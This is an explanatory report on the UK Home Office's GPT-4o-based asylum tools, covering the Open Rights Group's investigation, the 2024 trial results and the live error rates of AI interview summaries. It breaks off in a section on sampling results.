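# The Open Rights Group report on the Home Office's use of ChatGPT technology in asylum decisions

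## How does the Home Office decide asylum claims, and what do its two AI tools do?

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides which asylum seekers may stay in the country as refugees. Since July 2025, the caseworkers who make these decisions have been able to ask an AI search assistant about an applicant's home country. Since April 2026, they have also had AI summaries of the long interviews in which applicants explain why they fled. Both tools use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting likely next words.

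The Open Rights Group (ORG), a British digital rights organisation, wants the tools banned. On 12 October 2026 it published the results of a six-month investigation as *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The Home Office says trained caseworkers make every decision. Its spokesperson told the magazine WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Much of the dispute depends on when the tools are used in processing a claim and what else the caseworker reads at that point.

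### From registration to appeal

Suppose an asylum applicant left her country after police detained her for handing out an opposition party's leaflets. Her claim would go through the four steps for adult applicants described in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned.

An applicant first registers her claim. Officials take her biometric information, ask for her documents and hold a screening interview. The government's guide for applicants, *Claim asylum in the UK*, explains that some people receive protection without a further interview because the screening and a questionnaire already provide enough evidence.

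Otherwise she has a substantive interview, where she must explain her case in detail. Most of these interviews now take place by video call, with an interpreter if needed. The interviewer has already read her screening answers, any written statement and the relevant country policy and information notes (CPINs). The Home Office publishes these notes to describe conditions in a country and explain how officials should assess claims from it. The interviewer types the questions and answers during the interview, which is also audio-recorded.

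The Home Office's *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025), its instructions to interviewers, requires interpreters to stay as close to word for word as English allows and forbids them to summarise. But in an audit by UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, auditors noted interpreting problems in half of the interviews they observed, according to findings reproduced by EIN, an immigration law information service. Some interpreters summarised answers instead of translating them in full. So even before an AI tool processes the transcript, it may differ from what the applicant said.

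The applicant gets a paper copy of the transcript after a face-to-face interview. After a video interview, the Home Office emails it to her, within seven days where possible, and she can ask for the audio. Interviewers read the transcript back only in exceptional circumstances, so she and her legal adviser have to check it afterwards. They can send corrections and ask for time to send further evidence. If she did not get the transcript or recording on the day of the interview, that time starts when she receives the transcript, and the caseworker must not refuse the claim before it ends.

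Then a caseworker decides. A caseworker who didn't interview the applicant knows her only from the file. For claims made after 28 June 2022, the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 sets a two-stage test. The caseworker first asks whether it is more likely than not that she has a characteristic that could lead to persecution (here, her political opinion) and that she fears persecution because of it. If so, the caseworker asks whether there is a reasonable likelihood, a lower standard of proof, that she would face persecution on return without protection from it. The interview supplies most of the evidence about who she is and what she fears, and the country notes supply much of the evidence about what would happen to her. The Home Office has built one AI tool for each of these sources.

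The Home Office sends the applicant a written decision, which may grant refugee status, humanitarian protection or a limited permission to stay, or refuse her claim. After a refusal she can ordinarily appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears the case, though the government has proposed replacing this route with an independent appeals body. She has no right of appeal if the Home Office certifies her claim as "clearly unfounded". The Immigration Rules give her timely access to the written report of her interview, partly so that she can use it in an appeal.

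### Why a date can count against an applicant

People who flee persecution often have no proof of it, as the Home Office acknowledges in its instructions to interviewers. The caseworker therefore has to judge whether the applicant's account is believable, and one common way is to compare what she said at different stages. For example, she might say at her screening interview that police detained her in March 2021, then say May 2021 at her substantive interview. *Prepare for an asylum interview*, by the advice charity Citizens Advice, warns applicants to make sure that what they say matches their screening interview, because the Home Office could use a mismatch against them.

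Official policy is less strict than that warning suggests. The Home Office tells its interviewers that the substance of an event may matter more than its exact date, that an interview should not become a memory test, and that torture and other trauma can damage a person's recall. Interviewers must also give applicants a chance to explain contradictions. If a refusal rests on a contradiction the applicant had no chance to explain, the department says there is "a real risk that the decision will be flawed". But the same instructions say that applicants who contradict their written evidence may cast doubt on it. A wrong date can therefore give the caseworker a reason for doubt, which the applicant then has to remove, but it does not automatically defeat the claim.

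Some dates matter legally because section 8 of the Asylum and Immigration (Treatment of Claimants, etc.) Act 2004 requires caseworkers to treat certain conduct as potentially damaging to a claimant's credibility. This includes not taking a reasonable opportunity to claim asylum in a safe country on the way, and claiming only after an arrest under immigration powers despite an earlier chance to do so. Whether either applies can depend on when the claimant arrived somewhere and how long she stayed.

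All these protections depend on the applicant knowing about the discrepancy. She can find one in the transcript and write in about it, but if the transcript has March and an AI summary has May, she can't find the discrepancy by reading the transcript.

### The summary tool

The Home Office calls this tool Asylum Case Summarisation, or ACS. It works from the transcript of a substantive interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. A person typed the transcript. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said in a written answer to Parliament on 21 April that the Home Office did not use AI software to transcribe asylum interviews (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). According to a contract notice reposted by the procurement site Stotles, a supplier extracts old and new transcripts from the department's digital interview system to support "AI-enabled text extraction and analytics" in asylum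 and immigration casework. The notice does not mention ACS by name.

The tool sends the language model the transcript and a prompt, which is a set of written instructions about what the summary should contain. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. The software selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a signal to stop. The model has been trained so that, after a long document and an instruction to summarise, the likely continuation is a shorter text on the same subject.

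That basic procedure has no step for copying important sentences from the transcript or for checking the finished summary against it. The summary may repeat the applicant's words, rephrase them, merge two answers she gave twenty pages apart, or leave one of them out. It may also contain something she never said. Specialists call this a hallucination, meaning false content that a language model presents as fact. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from ORG and SOAS University of London, points out that the wording of the prompt affects which facts appear in the summary, and that the Home Office has refused to disclose that wording.

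According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), the Home Office says the tool "does not learn and change based on user interaction". This is normal for a language model, whose internal numbers stay fixed after training, so one applicant's interview does not alter the next applicant's summary. ORG objects that the tool's behaviour can still change if Microsoft replaces the model version it hosts or if somebody edits the prompt. The objection is sound, but ORG offers no evidence that either has happened.

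The summary tool produces a short document for the caseworker. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes its purpose as speeding up a caseworker's "(re)familiarisation" with a case, and users in the trial described it as a refresher. The trial summaries did not include page or question numbers for finding the source passages in the transcript. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice. Specialists read every summary before any caseworker did, and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete.

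The applicant does not receive the summary, cannot correct it and does not learn that it exists. When asked whether the Home Office would tell people about the tools, Norris (2026) replied in *Asylum*, a written answer of 28 April, that it gives claimants no details of its processes or tools and that the introduction of AI had not changed this. There is some logic in that, since she would not receive a caseworker's private notes either, but the comparison holds only if the summary works like a set of notes, made and used by someone who has also read the original.

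### The policy search tool

To use Asylum Policy Search (APS), a caseworker types a question into a chat window. For the imaginary applicant, the question might be how the authorities treat people who distribute leaflets for her party. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer of 13 April, described the tool as finding and summarising the country notes relevant to the question. According to the Home Office evaluation, it also draws on Country of Origin Information Requests. Caseworkers in the trial used the tool both before the interview and when they wrote the decision.

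Without documents to draw on, a language model can only generate text from patterns it learned in training, so its account of a country may be years out of date or wrong. A search assistant reduces that problem by looking up information first. Usually, software splits the documents into passages in advance and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It converts the caseworker's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt with the question. The model then generates an answer from those passages, token by token, as it does when summarising. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The Home Office evaluation says only that its tool "finds and summarises", so the details may differ.

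An answer can be wrong because the search missed the relevant passage or because the model misstated a passage that the search found. Even an accurate answer is limited by the country notes, which themselves summarise other reports. ORG's January briefing describes the tool's answers as "summaries of summaries", and they are only as current as the notes.

The policy search tool gives the caseworker a written reply with references to follow, unlike the interview summary tool. In the trial, users reported that 82 per cent of queries produced sufficient information and references. ORG's briefing links a complaint about missing references to the policy search pilot, but the evaluation records that complaint about the interview summaries. The Home Office designed the search tool on the assumption that caseworkers still need to open the full note. Like the summary, the reply goes to the caseworker,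 and the applicant does not see it.

### Why it matters that both tools write

The two Home Office tools generate new sentences for the caseworker to read. Older software for long documents, such as a keyword search for "detained" or an index, only points to the existing text. If it fails, the reader may miss a passage, but every passage they see is one somebody wrote. The Home Office says the summary tool will "extract and summarise", which sounds closer to copying than it is.

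ORG's legal opinion relies heavily on this difference. The law requires a caseworker to consider every material fact, and the opinion argues that tools which filter and restate the facts can remove a crucial one before the caseworker sees it. The Home Office replies that the original remains on file and caseworkers have to read it. In *Asylum*, another written answer of 28 April, Norris (2026) told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim.

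If caseworkers read the full transcript, a faulty summary wastes some time and perhaps affects their first impression. If a busy caseworker relies on the summary and skims the rest, the model's wording in effect becomes part of the evidence. Alsherif and Deen write that caseworkers have no obligation to verify the AI text against its source. That is compatible with what Norris said, because caseworkers can have a duty to read the transcript without having a duty to compare the summary with it line by line. A caseworker could read the transcript as required and still remember a wrong date from the summary they read first.

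### ChatGPT, GPT-4 or GPT-4o?

The title of ORG's October report is misleading if taken literally, because "ChatGPT" is the public chatbot of the American company OpenAI. ORG explains in the body of the report that both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through Azure AI Foundry, a Microsoft service on which organisations build their own applications. The title refers to ChatGPT because GPT-4o has also powered that chatbot. Caseworkers use Home Office applications, which send text to the model under the department's own instructions, and do not paste interviews into the public ChatGPT website.

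The sources do not agree on the model either. In January 2026 ORG itself wrote "GPT-4" and "ChatGPT-4". Bot Mutiny relays WIRED's report that the tools use the GPT-4 model of 2023, and attributes this to documents that ORG obtained. GPT-4o is a different model, which OpenAI released in May 2024, the month the first pilot began. A switch of models between pilot and roll-out would explain the discrepancy, as would loose use of "GPT-4" for the whole family. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) found no published government document that names the model. GPT-4o is better supported, since ORG names it in both its June briefing and its October report, but the evidence for it comes only from ORG.

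The contractor's identity is even less certain. ORG's January briefing states that the Home Office developed the tools with a company called Methods Analytics, citing a LinkedIn post. The consultancy Methods says on its blog that one of its employees was in the Home Office team that "designed and delivered a rigorous evaluation" of both tools. This confirms that the company had a part in testing the tools, but not that it built them.

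### The roll-out

The Home Office piloted both tools in 2024. Caseworkers tried the summary tool in two eight-week phases, in May and June and in September and October, and colleagues in other units tried the policy search tool from October to December. The department published its evaluation on 29 April 2025 and recommended addressing the limitations it had found before any full roll-out.

The policy search tool went to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025, but the summary tool took longer. In *Asylum*, a written answer of 25 November, Norris (2025) promised a full roll-out "in the new year" and said the department was also working on an assistant to help caseworkers write letters. Norris then gave two conflicting answers on 28 April 2026, saying in one that the summary tool had become operational the day before and in the other that it had yet to start.

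ORG writes that the Home Office now uses the tools "in every asylum decision". Ministers have confirmed only that policy search is available to every caseworker and that the summary tool is in operation. This doesn't establish how often caseworkers use either tool, or on which claims.

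## What did the Open Rights Group investigate, and what does its report say?

The Home Office published an evaluation of its 2024 trials, but facts about the roll-out of the live tools have mostly emerged in replies to MPs and to freedom of information (FOI) requests, which are legal requests for information held by a public body. ORG spent six months gathering such replies, and its October report is mainly an analysis of them.

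ORG already opposed the use of AI in immigration decisions when it began its investigation. It runs a campaign called "Ban AI in immigration decisions" and asks supporters to lobby their MPs. In April, one supporter published a letter to the MP Layla Moran on a personal blog, under the title *AI is being used inappropriately in asylum cases* (2026). The supporter introduced it as another note written "at the behest of the Open Rights Group" and told Moran that errors and bias are "core features of AI systems".

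The campaign's name is blunter than some of ORG's other statements. In Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), the barristers record that ORG accepts AI may bring benefits such as lower costs, but believes these must not come at the expense of basic legal protections. The October report calls on the Home Office to suspend the tools and sets conditions for any use of AI in asylum decisions. Someone who thinks the department could fix the tools might accept both positions without wanting a permanent ban. In January, though, ORG wrote that using ChatGPT-4 in asylum decisions "will not improve accuracy or efficiency", and that the money would do more good if spent on training and extra staff.

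### ORG's earlier work on the tools

That January statement comes from *Automating the Hostile Environment*, the policy paper in which ORG first made its case. The summary tool had not yet gone live, so ORG relied on the Home Office's evaluation, an FOI response in which the department refused to release the prompts, and general facts about language models.

ORG did not support some of the paper's arguments well enough. It warned that these models learn largely from English-language, Western text, which makes them risky for summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English. But an interpreter puts the applicant's answers into English before the model processes the transcript, so the warning applies more to names, places and customs that are rare in the training text than to the applicant's language. ORG made a stronger point when it noted that the published trial results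 did not show whether faulty summaries were more common for particular nationalities, languages or kinds of case.

In March, ORG published the 84-page legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters of Cloisters Chambers and Joshua Jackson of Doughty Street Chambers. According to EIN, they concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of AI are likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about it. The opinion is advice to a client, and no court has to follow it. On the web page that introduces it, *Legal Opinion*, ORG says the document is meant to show civil society groups how to evaluate government AI, "whether through dialogue or litigation".

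The June briefing, by Sara Alsherif of ORG with Sanjana Deen of SOAS, is part of a SOAS series for government and Parliament. Alsherif and Deen objected that the Home Office did not tell applicants about the tools, had published no impact assessments and had described its training only vaguely. They also argued that having a person sign the decision is a weak safeguard when that person first reads text generated by an AI tool. They called for both tools to be suspended immediately.

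ORG therefore wanted the tools suspended even before it had any results from their live use. The results it obtained later can strengthen its case for suspension.

### Six months of questions

Bell Ribeiro-Addy, an MP from the governing Labour Party, and Carla Denyer, a Green Party MP, helped with the investigation. Between March and August 2026 they tabled eleven written questions, which ministers have to answer on the record, and wrote two letters to the minister. Ribeiro-Addy is an ally of the campaign. ORG published a wider report on AI in the immigration system on 27 October, and its press release, *New report*, quoted Ribeiro-Addy calling the report a chance to break with the Home Office's "toxic record of failure".

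Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Ribeiro-Addy*, an archive of parliamentary questions, includes three from 25 March about the tools. The MP asked how the Home Office ensured that automated tools in the asylum process complied with data protection and equality law, whether it had issued operating procedures and guidance for the two tools, and whether the policy search tool generated or informed decisions.

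The written questions produced little information. The Home Office gave identical answers to the question about procedures and the question about decisions. It said that the policy search tool had no standard operating procedure, but did not say whether the summary tool had one. Another question, in April, was about how the department tells applicants about AI and what process exists for correcting errors. On errors, Norris answered only that staff follow existing quality control processes and use feedback mechanisms.

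The MPs pressed further by letter. Norris wrote to Ribeiro-Addy on 22 June, and Anna Turley, who took over as minister in July, wrote on 7 August. According to Illingworth, Norris pointed to a monthly check on whether caseworkers read all the evidence, and Turley confirmed that this check does not cover the AI summaries. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Turley also confirmed that testing of the policy search tool had stopped. In April the department had said it was continuing.

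The number of FOI requests is less clear. On the web page for its October report, Open Rights Group lists "six FOI responses" among its sources. Illingworth counts ten requests and says the Home Office refused five of them because answering would cost too much. If ORG counted only the responses that gave it information, that would leave five, and neither source explains the sixth. Perhaps the department answered one request in two parts, or released some useful information while refusing another.

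The law allows a public body to refuse a request on cost grounds if finding the information would take too much staff time. Such a refusal doesn't show that the Home Office had something to hide, though it may mean that the department doesn't keep the information in an easily searchable form. The FOI responses the Home Office did give include the results of its own checks on live summaries, the most important new evidence in the October report. Some of the correspondence is on WhatDoTheyKnow, a public website for FOI requests, where readers can compare it with ORG's account.

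### Findings and recommendations

The full report is 20 pages long. Open Rights Group puts eight findings at the front, in this order:

1. The Home Office still does not tell applicants when AI summarises their case or country information.
2. The summary tool's error rate is higher in dip sampling, where specialists mark a small selection of live summaries, than it was in the trial.
3. The AI summaries have no quality assurance.
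4. The text from the policy search tool has no quality control.
5. Home Office specialists checked just 0.3 per cent of the summaries that the tool generated between April and July.
6. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit.
7. It has not added the tools to the public register of algorithms that departments use, known as the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Hub.
8. It has made no effort to bring its use of the tools into line with the AI Playbook, the government's guidance of February 2025 on how departments should use AI.

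ORG goes too far in saying that the summaries have no quality assurance, because two of the other findings depend on specialists having checked some of them. But ORG is right that the routine checks miss errors in the summaries. Norris told Parliament in April that those checks assess whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. A caseworker could pass that check after using a summary with the wrong date.

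ORG also complains that the Home Office withheld key information about staff training, the prompts and its testing, and sometimes gave contradictory replies. ORG uses Home Office statistics to question whether the tools have made the system more efficient.

The report ends with four recommendations to the Home Office:

1. Suspend both tools in asylum casework and take steps to protect the applicants they have already affected.
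2. Commission an independent evaluation and audit of how accurate both tools are in live use, and publish the findings.
3. Ask the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, the official who inspects the department's asylum work, to open an inspection into the tools.
4. Use no AI in asylum decision-making without proper consultation, compliance with domestic and international law, and full respect for human rights.

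The main new demand since June is an audit of accuracy in live use. Alsherif and Deen had already asked for a suspension, an inspection, remedies for applicants and consultation before any future deployment.

### How far documents and official answers can go

ORG did not test either tool, see a summary from a live case or trace a named applicant's claim from interview to decision. It would have struggled to do so because applicants can give campaigners their transcripts but have no summaries to compare them with, and the prompt is secret. Illingworth reconstructed a prompt as a substitute and ran it a hundred times on a mock interview. That can show how much such summaries vary, but the Home Office's own prompt may work better or worse.

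Official answers are good evidence of what the Home Office admits. Turley writes that applicants "are not specifically told" about the AI, and ORG's political aims don't affect whether that is true. Anyone can also check the register of algorithms, where Illingworth found neither tool.

The main error figures also come from the Home Office. In April Norris gave Parliament the same figure that ORG uses for faulty trial summaries, 9 per cent, and called it "a small proportion". In January ORG had described those summaries as "so flawed" that the department had to remove them. The two sides disagree about how much error an asylum system can tolerate.

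ORG's own contribution is its comparison and interpretation of these figures, which need more care. Its claim that errors have risen since the trial holds only if specialists marked the summaries to a similar standard both times. The 0.3 per cent figure uses an estimate of about 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

ORG also sometimes claims more than the answer it cites supports. In April an MP asked whether the Home Office had used the AI Playbook for its asylum tools. Norris replied that the department follows government guidance for all AI development, but that the asylum pilots predated the Playbook. Alsherif and Deen reported this as confirmation that the Home Office "did not follow" the Playbook's principles, which Norris had not said. But Norris explained only the pilots and avoided the more important question of the tools'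 general use, which began for both after the Playbook came out. This is good reason to doubt that the department followed the guidance, but this answer alone can't support the October finding that it made "no effort" to do so.

A similar problem arises when the Home Office withholds a document. In its March press release, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, Open Rights Group noted that the department had published no Equality Impact Assessment (EIA) for either tool. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it had met the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics such as race or sex. That was fair, but in June Alsherif and Deen wrote that "without an EIA" the department could not demonstrate compliance, as if no assessment existed. The Home Office had by then told Ribeiro-Addy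 that it completed assessments for both tools before the pilots.

Open Rights Group (ORG) concludes that its findings "suggest" the Home Office rolled out the tools without proper testing, quality assurance and training. The evidence on quality assurance is fairly strong, because it includes the department's own sampling results and Turley's letter. The conclusion about training calls for more caution. ORG was refused details of the training, while Norris says caseworkers received "comprehensive training" on the policy search tool before it went live. Nobody outside the department can judge whether that description is fair without seeing the training materials.

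This method also cannot show whether a faulty summary has changed the outcome of a claim. ORG's warning that the Home Office's approach "could have catastrophic consequences" describes a risk. To find out how often such harm occurs, someone would have to compare the transcript, summary and decision in many cases. Only the Home Office holds all of these records, which is a good argument for the audit ORG recommends.

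The Open Rights Group is campaigning for a ban, so it had little reason to investigate how often caseworkers working without AI misremember a date or overlook an answer in a long transcript. None of its eight findings includes that comparison. A high error rate in the AI summaries is a reason to worry about them, but without an error rate for unaided caseworkers, it doesn't show whether asylum decisions have become less accurate since the tools were introduced.

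## What did the Home Office's own trial of the tools find?

In 2024 the Home Office compared caseworkers who had the tools with colleagues who did not. Its evaluation, published on 29 April 2025, reported that both tools saved time and neither appeared to change the quality of decisions. But specialists had already withdrawn the AI summaries they judged faulty, so the caseworkers never used the ones most likely to mislead them.

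### How the trial worked

The Home Office wanted to know whether the tools made casework faster, changed the quality of decisions or had unintended effects. It also asked whether they gave caseworkers the information they needed, how users felt about them and whether they saved money. It tested each tool in a different pair of decision-making units, the offices where caseworkers interview applicants and decide claims. Each test compared a group that had the tool with a group that did not.

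| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses from users | 26, then 6 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

Caseworkers in both groups logged information about each case themselves. The Home Office then surveyed and interviewed people from the test groups. It left out the six survey responses from the second phase of the summary pilot because there were so few.

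The department chose units that were available to take part, and warns that they may not represent the others. It does not explain how it divided caseworkers between the groups, or whether each unit had caseworkers in both. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so fast and slow readers tend to be evenly split between the groups. Without randomisation, a difference in results may partly be due to differences between the caseworkers or their units.

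### The summaries that specialists removed

Technical specialists, whose usual work includes marking caseworkers' decisions, judged 9 per cent of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases as usual, without a summary. The Home Office does not give the total number of summaries. If it was close to the 334 logged cases, the specialists removed about 30, and chance could easily have moved the 9 per cent figure by two or three percentage points in either direction.

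It is also unclear what the specialists counted as an error. According to the legal opinion for Open Rights Group, the department has not published how it measured accuracy or how good a summary had to be. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model invented facts in the rejected summaries or made more ordinary mistakes, such as mixing up two answers. The 9 per cent could include both wrong dates of arrest and missing details about a cousin, though a wrong date is much more serious.

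All the other results for the summary tool cover only the summaries that passed this check. If caseworkers received every summary, and the tool performed as it did in the trial, about one in eleven would be one that a specialist would have withheld. The trial cannot show how caseworkers would respond to these summaries. They might notice the mistake and lose time correcting it, or miss it and carry it into the decision.

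### Did the summaries save time?

The test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, or 32 per cent. That implies about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and 49 minutes with it. Some users said they saved little time because the summaries lacked references to the transcript, so anyone who wanted to check a statement had to search for it.

Removing the faulty summaries may have exaggerated the time saved. The tool might be more likely to fail on long or confusing interviews. If so, the specialists took difficult cases out of the test group, while the comparison group kept its difficult cases. If the removed cases would have taken twice as long as average, leaving them out would cut the test group's average by about seven minutes, even if the summaries saved no time. The Home Office does not say whether the withdrawn cases stayed in the log, so this may not have happened.

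The 23-minute saving also leaves out the time specialists spent checking the summaries. If a specialist has to compare each summary with a 50-page transcript, the department may lose much of the time the caseworker saves. Dropping the check would preserve the saving but remove the safeguard used in the trial.

The time saving is also hard to interpret, because caseworkers still had to read the transcript and the recorded times don't show why they got through it so much faster. Knowing the outline may have made a long interview easier to read. But caseworkers would also finish sooner if they skimmed the parts that the summary seemed to cover, which is the over-reliance the Home Office wanted to avoid.

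The department used interviews to look for over-reliance. None of the interviewees thought the summary had influenced their decisions or could influence them. This is weak evidence, because people often don't know what has influenced them, and few would want to tell their employer that they had skipped part of an applicant's interview.

### Six caseworkers with doubts

The Home Office reports that 77 per cent of users who answered the survey said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 65 per cent would continue to use the tool. Only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the information.

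Critics have often quoted the last figure, 23 per cent, as nearly a quarter of caseworkers. The Home Office does not state how many people that was, but all four percentages match whole numbers out of the 26 survey responses, and 23 per cent would be six people. Another 34 caseworkers in that phase did not respond, and they may have been more or less enthusiastic. But the six had doubts about summaries that a specialist had already approved, which makes their answer more worrying than if the summaries had been unchecked.

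### Did the summaries affect the quality of decisions?

To test this, reviewers used Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system, to mark a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and did not blame the tool for any decision they faulted. The department concluded that the summaries had neither improved nor harmed decision quality.

The Home Office did not publish the number of decisions reviewed or the proportion upheld. Even if reviewers had marked every logged case and found half of the decisions satisfactory in each group, the trial could have missed a real difference of about eleven percentage points, because the comparison group had only 95 cases.

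Half is a realistic figure for the period. The borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 51 per cent of decisions sampled in the main adult units between April 2024 and March 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75 per cent. Another 7 per cent received the lowest score, which is given for a probably wrong outcome or a serious error on a matter such as safeguarding. So even if the tool had no effect on quality, caseworkers using it still fell well short of the department's own target.

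Tuckett also gives reasons to doubt the marking. When senior caseworkers checked technical specialists' work on decisions during the same twelve months, they rated only 28 per cent of it satisfactory, and some units were not doing these checks when inspectors visited in 2025. The Home Office does not name the specialists who screened the AI summaries, but they had the same job title. If they worked to a similar standard, the 9 per cent figure could also be too high or too low.

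It is also unclear whether the reviewers saw the summaries. A reviewer who had only the transcript and the decision could spot a wrong date but could not trace it to the AI.

The Home Office also looked for unfair effects on particular groups. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the test and comparison groups. The department acknowledges that the pilot was too small to check every characteristic and that it would need to keep monitoring for such effects.

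### The policy search tool

Caseworkers with the policy search tool spent 37 minutes less per case on country research than those without it, saving about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when writing the decision. The two groups' cases had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases probably don't explain the difference. The Home Office does not report a similar check for the summary tool's time saving.

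Although the tools supposedly saved time, the test group logged about five cases per person, while the comparison group logged about seven. Some caseworkers may have forgotten to fill in the log or had other work to do. But if they recorded their cases unevenly, they may not have recorded their time carefully either.

The Home Office asked users whether they trusted the tool's accuracy, and reports no separate test of its answers. Of the 39 survey respondents, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the country notes accurately and two (5 per cent) were not. In a legal opinion for Open Rights Group, lawyers object that confidence is not an objective measure of error. The objection is strong because a caseworker who accepts a wrong answer without opening the original note will also report being confident. The 5 per cent is therefore not an error rate, and it makes little sense to compare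 it with the 9 per cent for summaries.

Users were less keen on this tool than on the summaries. Only 54 per cent said they would continue using it, and some saw no benefit over searching the notes themselves. Three-quarters wanted improvements, such as access to more sources. The Home Office replied that it had limited the tool to preserve caseworkers' independence. Its quality review again found similar results in both groups, and the department again did not publish how many decisions it had sampled.

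### From a small trial to "an hour per case"

The Home Office announced the roll-out the day before it published the evaluation. According to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, the Home Office said in its press release that the technology could save caseworkers "up to an hour per case". Nobody in the trial tested the two tools together. The average savings of 23 and 37 minutes, which add up to an hour, came from different caseworkers in different units.

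The Home Office wrote in its evaluation that it needed a larger sample to judge value for money, so its question about cost went unanswered. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations, monitoring the tools closely in the early stages of a roll-out, and carrying out a full evaluation after deployment.

### The criticism in 2025

In Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, published in May 2025, Martha Dark, founder of the technology campaign group Foxglove, warned of "potentially lethal consequences" from faulty summaries. She argued that having a human make the decision is little protection if that person relies on an inaccurate summary. The trial can't show whether she is right, because the specialists removed the inaccurate summaries they found before caseworkers could rely on them.

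Enver Solomon, chief executive of the Refugee Council, told Context that life-or-death decisions should not become "a testing ground for the technology" without careful thought. The charity said earlier attempts to speed up the system had led to poor decisions, more appeals and a bigger backlog in the courts. The Home Office measured the time caseworkers spent on the first decision but published no appeal results from the trial. It is unlikely to have had many by then, because appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average, according to EIN.

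One of the critics' claims was wrong. The Home Office had reported that 42 per cent of survey respondents thought the summaries gave them the right *amount* of information. Context reported this as fewer than half of caseworkers saying that the tool gave them the *correct* information. Campbell then cited Context's report in a Foxglove article, *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, as saying that half of the caseworkers had received incorrect information. The survey result doesn't support this, because someone who finds a summary too short or too long may still think it is accurate.

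Campbell had a stronger argument in asking whether errors in nearly one in ten summaries could count as a "small proportion" when applicants' lives may be at stake. He also gave the Home Office some credit for running trials and publishing assessments at all, which he considered an improvement on its earlier use of algorithms.

Later that year, Foxglove called on the Home Office to pause the roll-out until it explained how it would deal with the errors. A Home Office spokesperson replied that the technology would help caseworkers make "accurate, evidence-based decisions" and spend less time on administrative tasks, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The spokesperson did not explain who would catch the faulty summaries once specialists stopped reading them all.

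The department was still relying on the trial a year after publishing it. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris cited the trial's figures for the summary tool and gave no error rate for policy search. He said the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. That is some reassurance about the design, but the groups were still small, and the trial doesn't show how unfiltered summaries perform.

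Outsiders have little chance of examining the trial more closely. In June 2026 the information regulator ruled that the Home Office could withhold further information about the pilot evaluation, partly because it had been supplied in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). In October the department told WIRED that it had "already committed to publishing updated evaluations" of the roll-out, according to Bot Mutiny.

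## How often do the AI interview summaries fail in live use?

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists marked 203 AI interview summaries from live casework and failed 45 of them, or 22 per cent. They also gave 56 summaries a second review and failed 30. The Home Office disclosed these results in reply to freedom of information requests. They are the only public figures on the summary tool's accuracy since its launch.

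ORG says the tool's error rate is higher than in the 2024 trial, when specialists withdrew 9 per cent of summaries. The new results point that way, but the specialists followed different rules in the trial and in live use, so it is hard to say whether the summaries have become worse, or by how much.

### Two failure rates from one sample

According to Illingworth, a summary goes to a second review if it fails the first marking or if somebody flags it. ORG calculates the failure rate at each stage as a share of the full sample of 203 summaries. The first marking failed 45 summaries (22 per cent), and the second review failed 30 (15 per cent).

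Both percentages describe the same 203 summaries, so adding them together to get 37 per cent would be wrong. The 30 failures are also 54 per cent of the 56 summaries in the second review, but that review covered only summaries someone had already doubted.

If the second review is the Home Office's final verdict, 15 per cent is the better estimate of how many summaries its own specialists consider unusable. It may be too low, because a summary that passed the first review got a second one only if somebody flagged it. A second reviewer could therefore overturn a harsh mark, but would usually not see a lenient one.

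The specialists also seem to disagree with each other quite often. In the second review, they looked at 56 summaries and did not fail 26 of them. If the 56 included all 45 original failures, only 11 were other summaries, so the reviewers must have reversed at least 15 of the failures, or a third. With that much disagreement, a different marker might have failed some of the 139 summaries that passed.

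### The 19 summaries with no result

Illingworth reports that the specialists passed 139 of the 203 summaries and failed 45, but does not give a result for the other 19 or explain why it is missing.

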